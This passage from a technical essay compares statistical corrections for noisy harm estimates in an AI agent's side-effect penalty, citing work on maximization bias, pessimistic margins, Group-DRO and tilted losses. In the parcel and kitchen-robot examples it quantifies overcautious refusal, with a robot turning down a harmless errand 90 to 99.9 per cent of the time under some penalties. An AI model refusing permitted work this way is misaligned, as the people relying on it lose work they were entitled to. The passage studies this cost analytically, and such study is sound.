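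The robot could also split the data unequally, using nine tenths to identify the person and one tenth to measure the loss, then repeat this with each tenth in turn and average the ten results. In the example above, it would identify the right person about 63 per cent of the time and the estimate would average 1.9σ. Van Hasselt also describes the reverse, using one tenth to identify the person and nine tenths to measure the loss. This gives a steadier result, but the robot identifies the wrong person more often.

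Even with two halves, the robot can exchange their roles and average the two answers. Averaging reduces the variance but does not necessarily halve it, because the two answers are correlated (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022, *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*). None of these variants helps when the model is wrong, as in the disinfectant example.

### Correcting the maximum directly

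Another approach is to keep all the data together and subtract something from each estimate before taking the largest. For a largest loss, the formula of Chernozhukov and colleagues becomes

max over i of (Xᵢ − k·σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard error of each estimate and k is the same for everyone. To choose k, they simulate how large the largest error is likely to be, in units of its own standard error, and take the median. For 100 independent normal errors, k is 2.46.

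The subtraction is proportional to σᵢ, so it is largest for the noisiest estimates. In the earlier example with 99 residents and a guest whose error was three times theirs, the guest appeared worst off about 20 per cent of the time although nobody was harmed. The correction reduces this to less than 1 per cent.

Chernozhukov and colleagues show the same distortion in American survey data on wages. They estimated an upper limit on the share of college graduates who earn more than about $24 an hour. Each level of a test score gave its own limit, and the lowest was the one to use. The estimated limit was lowest at very high test scores, where it was least precise. After they corrected for precision, the lowest limit was at a quite different score.

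Under the guarantee described earlier, the corrected estimate of the largest loss falls below the true value at least half the time. This suits an economist who wants to avoid claiming too much, but it makes the estimate unsafe as an upper limit on harm. A k chosen for 100 possible victims is also too large when one person clearly loses the most. To reduce this problem, Chernozhukov and colleagues first eliminate candidates that are clearly not the extreme one, then choose k for those that remain.

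Waltz and Okhrin average the leading estimates instead. They start with the highest estimate and test whether each of the others is significantly lower. They discard those that are and average the rest, including the highest. In the notation of the error model, an estimate Xᵢ stays in the average if

(Xᵢ − Xₘₐₓ) / √(σᵢ² + σₘₐₓ²) ≥ z

where σₘₐₓ is the error of the highest estimate and z is a cut-off of zero or less that depends on the significance level. At a level of 50 per cent, z is zero and the result is the ordinary maximum. As the level approaches zero, more estimates enter the average, until the result is the mean of all of them. A designer can therefore adjust the bias gradually from too high to too low. A variant replaces the yes-or-no test with smoothly changing weights.

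The table compares these methods for 100 bystanders with equal errors, at most one of whom is harmed. The calculations use a 5 per cent significance level, a prior with mean 0 and ω = σ, and k = 2.46 without the preliminary elimination.

| Method | Nobody harmed | One person loses 3σ | One person loses 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest estimate | 2.5σ | 3.2σ | 5.0σ |
| Largest posterior mean | 1.3σ | 1.6σ | 2.5σ |
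| Split samples (two halves) | 0 | 1.1σ | 4.1σ |
| Subtracting k·σ | 0.05σ | 0.8σ | 2.5σ |
| Average of leading estimates | 0.9σ | 1.7σ | 4.4σ |

Every method that reduces the spurious harm also understates the real loss of 3σ. Reducing the bias also doesn't make it easier to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Subtracting the same k·σ from every estimate has the same effect as raising the threshold at which the robot refuses. Splitting the sample can even make detection worse. If the designer sets the threshold for each method to give false alarms 1 per cent of the time, using the largest estimate detects 90 per cent of 5σ losses to a single person, while a single split into two halves detects only 74 per cent.

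Waltz and Okhrin also let the learning agent choose the significance level. The agent occasionally follows the policy it estimates to be best, compares the rewards it receives with the values it had estimated, and adjusts the level to reduce the difference. A robot could adjust its penalty in a similar way if someone recorded the actual harm to bystanders. The records would have to include people who are hard to observe, or the adjustment would be correct only for people who are easy to observe.

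### Observing the people who matter most

All these methods replace one error with another, whereas better data reduce the error itself. If the robot can choose whom to observe next, the best person to observe depends on which penalty it uses.

If the penalty uses the mean or the sum, the robot should observe the people it knows least well. Suppose single observations are equally noisy, and the robot has watched each resident nine times and a guest once, so that its error is σ for each resident and 3σ for the guest. One more observation would reduce the error by 0.88σ for the guest but only 0.05σ for a resident. If all the bystanders count equally, observing the guest is about 17 times as useful by this measure.

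For a maximin penalty, the robot must also consider whether the person could be the worst off. Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, gives an example of estimating the lower of two groups' expected utilities, which are 1 and 10. Once the estimate for the second group is accurate to within 9 points, more data on that group have no value, and nearly all the effort should go to the first. Sampling both groups equally, or in proportion to their size, can waste much of the data, even though it may look fair.

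Cousins proposes an algorithm that repeats this reasoning as the data arrive. In each round, it estimates how much another batch of observations from each group would lower the upper limit on the overall harm, divides this by the cost of the batch, and samples the group with the highest ratio. This is partly meant to protect minorities, since researchers often have less data about them and a model can look fair to a small group in training but still serve its members badly.

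An agent that compares several actions can save further observations. Wang and Scarlett (2021), in *Max-Min Grouped Bandits*, study how to find the group whose worst member has the highest value, when every observation is noisy and the observer chooses which member to sample. For a side-effect penalty, each action is a group, and its members are the outcomes for the individual bystanders. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible losses for every bystander under every action and applies two rules:

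1. Stop observing a bystander under an action if someone else certainly loses more under that action.
2. Drop an action if its largest loss is certainly greater than the largest loss of another action.

Finding the worst-off person for each action separately and then comparing the results would be much slower. In Wang and Scarlett's example, restated as losses, the first action causes losses between 0 and 0.2 and the second causes losses between 0.9 and 0.99001. The two largest losses under the second action differ by only 0.00001. The number of observations needed to tell two losses apart scales with the inverse square of the difference between them, so finding out which of these two people is worse off would take billions of times as many observations as comparing the two actions. The robot can compare the actions without finding this out, because everyone loses more under the second action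 than anyone does under the first.

Wang and Scarlett also adapt a second algorithm. At each step, it selects the action whose worst loss could still turn out lowest, then observes the bystander who might lose most from that action. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* similarly recommends that decision-makers in general examine the most promising option hardest, as if trying to prove that it is not so good.

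The elimination algorithm finds the least harmful action, but it may stop while its estimate of that action's worst loss is still rough. A robot that weighs this loss against a task reward would need more data. The mathematical problem also assumes that observations take time but do no harm. If the only way to observe a cleaning product's effect on a student is to use it near her, doing so may harm her, so the robot would have to rely on questions, records or simulation.

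The robot is also more likely to err if it checks its estimates after every observation and stops as soon as they look precise enough, because each check is another chance to stop on estimates that look precise only by luck. Cousins therefore checks only at sample sizes that grow by a constant factor and divides the permitted probability of error among the checks. With five checks, for example, the robot could look after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 observations and allow a 1 per cent chance of error each time, for a total of at most 5 per cent.

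Often the robot cannot choose whom it observes. Cousins distinguishes three cases: the sampler chooses the group, each observation covers all the groups at once, or chance determines the group. A kitchen robot that watches whoever comes in is in the third case. If a guest accounts for one visit in 1,000, the robot will need about 100,000 visits to observe that guest 100 times, so asking the guest about allergies would be much quicker.

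## Pessimistic margins and rules between the sum and the maximum

Most of the corrections described so far lower the estimated harm. If a harm would be permanent, a designer may prefer to overestimate it by adding a pessimistic margin to each estimated loss. The margin is usually a multiple k of the estimate's standard deviation, so a noisier estimate gets a larger margin.

### The resident and the guest again

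In the earlier example, shrinkage gave the resident a posterior mean loss of 1.6 and the guest one of 0.8. The remaining uncertainty about each true loss has standard deviation

√(ω²σ² / (ω² + σ²))

which is 0.45 for the resident and 0.89 for the guest. The last column adds two of these standard deviations.

| Bystander | Raw estimate | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Mean plus margin |
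|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 2 | 1.6 | 0.45 | 2.49 |
| Guest | 4 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 2.59 |

The guest is worst off in the raw estimates, but after shrinkage the resident is. With the margin added, the guest is again ranked worst off for any k above 1.79. The margin also overstates the harm by design, so the penalty is now 2.59, while the expected largest loss for these two people was 1.72.

A person the robot has never observed has a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the same margin gives that person an estimated loss of 2. The robot would then protect this stranger ahead of someone known to lose 1.9.

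### What a margin does to each penalty

With a summed penalty, the agent tends to choose actions whose totals are low by luck, mostly noisy ones. In the earlier calculation with ten bystanders and ten harmless actions, five of which were noisy, it chose a noisy action 92 per cent of the time. Adding each total's standard deviation to it reduces this to 56 per cent, and adding twice the standard deviation reduces it to 16 per cent.

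The margin must be calculated for the total harm, because adding up a separate margin for each person gives too large a figure unless everyone's error is the same. For 100 bystanders with independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, a margin of two standard deviations on the total is 20σ, while separate margins of 2σ per person add up to 200σ.

An agent with a maximin penalty already avoids noisy actions, and adding a margin makes it avoid them more. The parcel robot refused a harmless errand worth 2σ about 90 per cent of the time. If it adds 0.5σ to every resident's estimated loss, it refuses 99.9 per cent of the time. A margin also makes the robot focus more on the people it knows least. In a group of 99 residents and a guest whose error is three times theirs, the guest appeared worst off about 20 per cent of the time when nobody was harmed. Adding a margin of two standard deviations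 of each person's own error raises this to 69 per cent.

A margin is more useful to a maximin penalty after shrinkage, because shrinkage made poorly known actions look safe. With 100 bystanders, the largest posterior mean averaged 2.24 for actions with an error of 0.5 and 1.12 for actions with an error of 2. Adding about 2.5 posterior standard deviations brings both to roughly 3.4. But an action with no observations would then score only 2.5, so the robot would still prefer it to the other two kinds of action.

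### Confidence sets for several parties

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024; since revised) adds pessimism to learning from the preferences of several parties, each a person or a group. The data show which of two answers each party preferred. Suppose half the parties value options A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 0.5 and 1. A single reward model fitted to all the comparisons cannot distinguish the three options, but separate models show that B is the compromise.

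Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate a reward function for each party. All the functions use the same few underlying features, so the parties' data support one another.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, containing every reward function that is still plausible given that party's comparisons.
3. Score each candidate policy by its welfare under the least favourable combination of plausible reward functions.
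4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Welfare can be the mean of the parties' values (utilitarian), the lowest of them (egalitarian) or their geometric mean (Nash). Because the rewards are linear in the features, the third step amounts to subtracting a margin from each party's estimated value, apart from the effect of a cap on parameter size. The margin is larger when the party's comparisons provide little information about what the policy would do.

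Zhong and colleagues then limit how far the chosen policy's welfare can fall short of the best possible. With high probability, the shortfall is at most a constant times

C* · √[(r² + d·r²·ln(d)/M + ln(M/δ)) / n]

for M parties with n comparisons each. Here d is the number of original features, r is the number of underlying ones and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C* measures how poorly the data cover the best policy for the party with the worst coverage. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

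The formula is the same for utilitarian and egalitarian welfare, but the theorem does not establish Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of welfare function mainly determines the social goal and has little effect on how hard the rewards are to learn. An upper bound only limits how large the shortfall can be. Neither the mean nor the minimum can be wrong by more than the largest individual error, so a proof that limits every party's error limits both, but their typical errors can still differ greatly. With 100 independent errors of standard deviation σ and equal true values, the largest error in either direction averages about 2.7σ. The minimum is too low by 2.5σ on average, while the mean is typically wrong by only 0.08σ.

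Showing that two rules are equally difficult would also require matching lower bounds. The paper proves a lower bound for Nash welfare, but even that bound leaves a gap of about √r below the upper bound. C* may also differ between the rules, since each has its own best policy.

The pessimistic mean in this method loses the advantage of averaging, because it assumes that every party's reward function is the least favourable one at once. The loss is easy to see in a second method in the paper, which averages the parties' preferences between two options and subtracts a margin proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of comparisons from the party with the fewest. Suppose 23 parties have each compared the two options 100 times and a 24th has done so only 4 times. The margin is then five times what it would be if all 24 had made 100 comparisons, but the standard error of the average is only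 about 1.4 times as large.

In a simulation with 24 parties, the pessimistic Nash method came closer to the best policy than three alternatives at every sample size. The alternatives lacked both the margins and the shared features, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of pessimism from the benefit of pooling information. The simulation also tested only the Nash version, so it provides no evidence on whether noise degrades the mean or the minimum more.

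### When small groups look better than they are

So far we have assumed that the estimates are correct on average before any margin is added. This is reasonable for data held out from training, but it fails when an agent judges its behaviour by the same data it learned from.

Suppose a robot predicts a student's arrival time by averaging m past arrivals with variance s². The average squared error of this prediction is s²(m − 1)/m on the arrivals it used and s²(m + 1)/m on new ones. With 100 past arrivals, these are 0.99s² and 1.01s². With two, they are 0.5s² and 1.5s², so the error on the past arrivals is a third of the error on new ones. Errors measured on held-out arrivals would be noisy for a rarely seen student, but they would not be too low on average.

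*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports an extreme version of this in Group-DRO, which trains a model on its worst group. On the CelebA portraits, a large network trained with standard settings classified every training image correctly, but only 41.1 per cent of the test images in the worst group. The training losses were close to zero in every group, so minimising the largest one could not correct the model any further.

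Stronger regularization reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the Waterbirds data, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, which had 56 training images. For the largest group, the difference was 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore minimised

max over groups g of (training loss of g + C/√n_g)

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant that the designer tunes. With C = 2, the addition is 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.04 for a group of 3,000.

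Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent on Waterbirds, but average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent. On CelebA, where the groups' gaps differed less, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7 to 87.8 per cent. Of the settings Sagawa and colleagues show for Waterbirds, C = 2 balanced the groups best, while C = 4 helped the small groups but hurt the larger ones.

Much of the adjustment corrects a bias rather than adding a pessimistic margin. Held-out estimates don't have this bias, so adding the adjustment to them further raises a maximum that is already too high on average.

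Sagawa and colleagues also note that the adjustment would not affect a model trained on average loss, because it would add the same constant whatever the model did. Similarly, a margin that depends only on how well the robot knows each person cannot change how a summed penalty ranks actions, although it can change whom a maximin penalty protects. To change the sum's ranking, the margin must differ between actions.

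### Trading benefit against estimation risk

Economists have developed margins of this kind for choosing public policies. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, propose choosing the policy with the highest value of

estimated benefit − k × standard error

They set k by simulating the largest standardized error among all the policies and taking, for example, its 95th percentile. In large samples, the chosen policy's true benefit is then at least as high as the figure reported for it, with a probability of about 95 per cent.

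This formula has the same form as the correction from *Intersection Bounds* but the opposite effect on caution. That correction subtracts from each person's estimated harm before taking the maximum over people, while this formula subtracts from each action's estimated benefit before taking the maximum over actions, which is the same as adding to the action's estimated harm.

For ten actions with independent errors, k is 2.57. In the earlier example with ten harmless actions and 100 bystanders, the robot understated the chosen action's total harm by 15σ on average. With this margin, it overstates the harm by about 10σ on average and understates it only 5 per cent of the time. The margin also favours doing nothing, because inaction has no error and needs no margin. If the robot can only run the parcel errand or do nothing, k is 1.64, and the robot with the summed penalty refuses the harmless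 errand 93 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent without the margin.

One of their examples uses estimates of the benefit, in dollars, that American social programmes produce per dollar of public spending. Among programmes for people over 25, the highest estimate was 1.39, with a standard error of 1.11, while another programme had an estimate of 1.16 and a standard error of only 0.04. For younger people, the plain rule would put all the money into the preschool programme Head Start (1.84, standard error 0.47), while the cautious rule divided it between Head Start and a college grant (1.43, standard error 0.38). Dividing the money helps because the two errors partly cancel. With k = 2, an equal split has a cautious value of 1.03, compared with 0.90 for Head Start alone.

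Chernozhukov and colleagues also ran four simulations based on three real trials, treating the published estimates as true. The first two simulations use different outcomes from the same vaccination trial. The table shows how far the chosen policy fell short of the best one, as a percentage of the best policy's benefit. The last two columns give the 95th percentile of this shortfall, which only one run in 20 exceeded.

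| Simulation | Average, plain rule | Average, with margin | 95th percentile, plain rule | 95th percentile, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccinations | 7.9% | 8.8% | 32.1% | 12.8% |
| Vaccinations per dollar | 1.7% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Informal saving | 15.9% | 28.1% | 33.9% | 41.5% |
| Alcohol and self-control | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 2.2% |

The margin reduced the worst shortfalls in the three simulations where at least one of the best policies had a precise estimate. In the saving simulation, it increased both the average and the worst shortfalls. Similarly, the margin would help a kitchen robot choose a cleaning product if a familiar one is among the best, but would worsen its choice if the best product is new. Always choosing the control option had the largest average shortfall in all four simulations, ranging from 1.4 to 66 per cent.

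*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) presents a method for choosing a policy that accounts for how the policy will later be tested. The method trades the expected improvement against the expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by its standard error in that test. The test reweights outcomes from past decisions, so it is more precise for policies that resemble those decisions. The method therefore moves away from past practice cautiously and often assigns options at random.

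Bastani and colleagues applied the cautious method to a trial in which a pharmacy chain sent about 680,000 patients one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. A model predicted that sending each patient the message with the best predicted result would raise the vaccination rate by 20 per cent. On separate test data, the rise was 3.5 per cent and not statistically significant. The cautious policy also achieved a rise of about 3.5 per cent, but its result was significant at the 95 per cent level, so the method made the gain easier to confirm but no larger. They acknowledge that the method's predictions were still far too optimistic.

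A margin based on random scatter cannot account for errors caused by a faulty model. In the disinfectant example, the data were unlimited and free of noise, so the usual standard error, and therefore the margin, would be zero.

### Three rules between the mean and the maximum

A designer can also combine the losses with a rule between the sum and the maximum, the simplest being to average the ten largest estimated losses. Among 100 unharmed bystanders, this produces about 1.73σ of spurious harm, compared with 2.51σ for the maximum.

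Generalized Gini weights give every loss some influence. The designer sorts the losses from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum in which the weights never increase down the list. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to measures of income inequality. Equal weights give the mean. Putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives minimum welfare, as *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) links the ordinary Gini index to weights that fall in equal steps. For 100 losses, these weights are proportional to 100, 99, 98 and so on, down to 1. When scaled to add up to one, they produce 0.55σ of spurious harm, close to the 0.56σ average for the larger of two errors. The Gini weights that Alamdari and colleagues suggested apply to expected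 returns instead of losses.

The third rule is the log-mean-exponential:

(1/t) · ln[(e^(tX₁) + … + e^(tXₙ)) / n]

This rule approaches the mean as the parameter t, called the tilt, approaches zero, and the maximum as t grows. For normal errors, e^(t·error) averages e^(t²σ²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by t gives about tσ²/2 of spurious harm when t is small. This formula gives 0.5σ at t = 1/σ and 1.0σ at t = 2/σ, and the actual averages for 100 bystanders are about 0.49σ and 0.94σ.

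The next table repeats the earlier detection exercise. Each rule has a threshold that gives false alarms for 1 per cent of harmless actions, and the entries show how much each victim must lose for the rule to exceed its threshold 90 per cent of the time. The figures for the three intermediate rules are approximate and assume the same independent normal errors.

| Rule | Spurious harm | One victim | Ten victims | All 100 |
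|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 36σ | 3.6σ | 0.36σ |
| Gini weights, equal steps | 0.55σ | 21σ | 2.7σ | 0.40σ |
| Log-mean-exponential, t = 1/σ | 0.49σ | 5.5σ | 2.2σ | 0.49σ |
| Average of the ten largest | 1.73σ | 9σ | 2.2σ | 0.75σ |
| Maximum | 2.51σ | 5.0σ | 2.9σ | 1.7σ |

The Gini weights lose most of the maximum's ability to detect a single victim, because the largest loss has a weight of only 2 per cent. Averaging the ten largest losses raises that weight to 10 per cent. In the parcel example, with a penalty weight of 1, this average would reduce refusals of the harmless errand from 90 per cent to about 9 per cent. But the robot would accept about a third of the errands that cause one resident a loss of 5σ, which the maximin penalty almost always blocks.

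The log-mean-exponential loses much less sensitivity to a single large loss. Once one loss is far above the rest, each further point of that loss adds almost a full point to the penalty. But the rule subtracts a fixed amount, (ln n)/t, from such a loss. With 100 bystanders and t = 1/σ, this is 4.6σ, so a single loss of 10σ counts as 5.4σ. The designer has to set the threshold or the penalty weight to allow for this.

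Exponential tilting also works well only when the tilt t suits the noise. At t = 0.5/σ, a single victim must lose about 7σ for the harm to be detected. Unequal errors also cause false alarms. If one of the 100 bystanders is a guest with an error of 3σ, the false alarm rate rises from 1 per cent to roughly 10 per cent, almost as high as the maximum's 12 per cent, while the mean's rate hardly changes. With heavy-tailed errors, e^(t·error) can have an infinite average, and one bad estimate can then determine the whole penalty.

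### Tilting against noise and towards the worst-off

In *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) use the log-mean-exponential to train machine-learning models. Each example influences training in proportion to e^(t × loss), so a positive tilt t gives more weight to examples with large losses and a negative tilt gives them less. For a class of standard models, they prove that raising a positive tilt never increases the trained model's largest loss and never reduces its average loss. A longer version, *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021), connects the rule to other ways of focusing on the worst losses.

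A negative tilt works well against random errors in the data. In one test, researchers trained a model to predict the activity of chemical compounds after replacing 40 per cent of the training targets with random values. Training on the average loss gave an error of 2.83 on clean test data. A tilt of −2 gave 1.10, close to the 1.07 of a model trained only on the clean examples.

*Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a negative tilt protects the model against outlier groups, while a positive one encourages fairness between groups. A single tilt cannot do both, so Li and colleagues combine the losses within each group using one tilt, and then combine the groups' results using another. A negative tilt within groups reduces the effect of faulty examples, and a positive tilt across groups gives more weight to the worst-performing group. They report that this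 two-level version clearly outperformed other methods on data with both unbalanced classes and noisy outliers.

For a side-effect penalty, the inner level would combine repeated observations of one bystander, and the outer level would combine the bystanders. For example, the robot might have ten observations of the guest's loss, nine of them 0 and one of them 10. Their mean is 1, which a tilt of −1 reduces to 0.11 and a tilt of +1 raises to 7.7. If the 10 was a recording error, the negative tilt gives by far the best estimate. If it was an allergic reaction, the negative tilt removes the only evidence of it before the outer level can protect the guest. Li and colleagues tested outliers that were random noise, so large losses were a sign of bad data. In the kitchen, a large loss may also be the harm the penalty is meant to prevent, so someone should ask the guest what happened on that visit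 before the robot discounts it.
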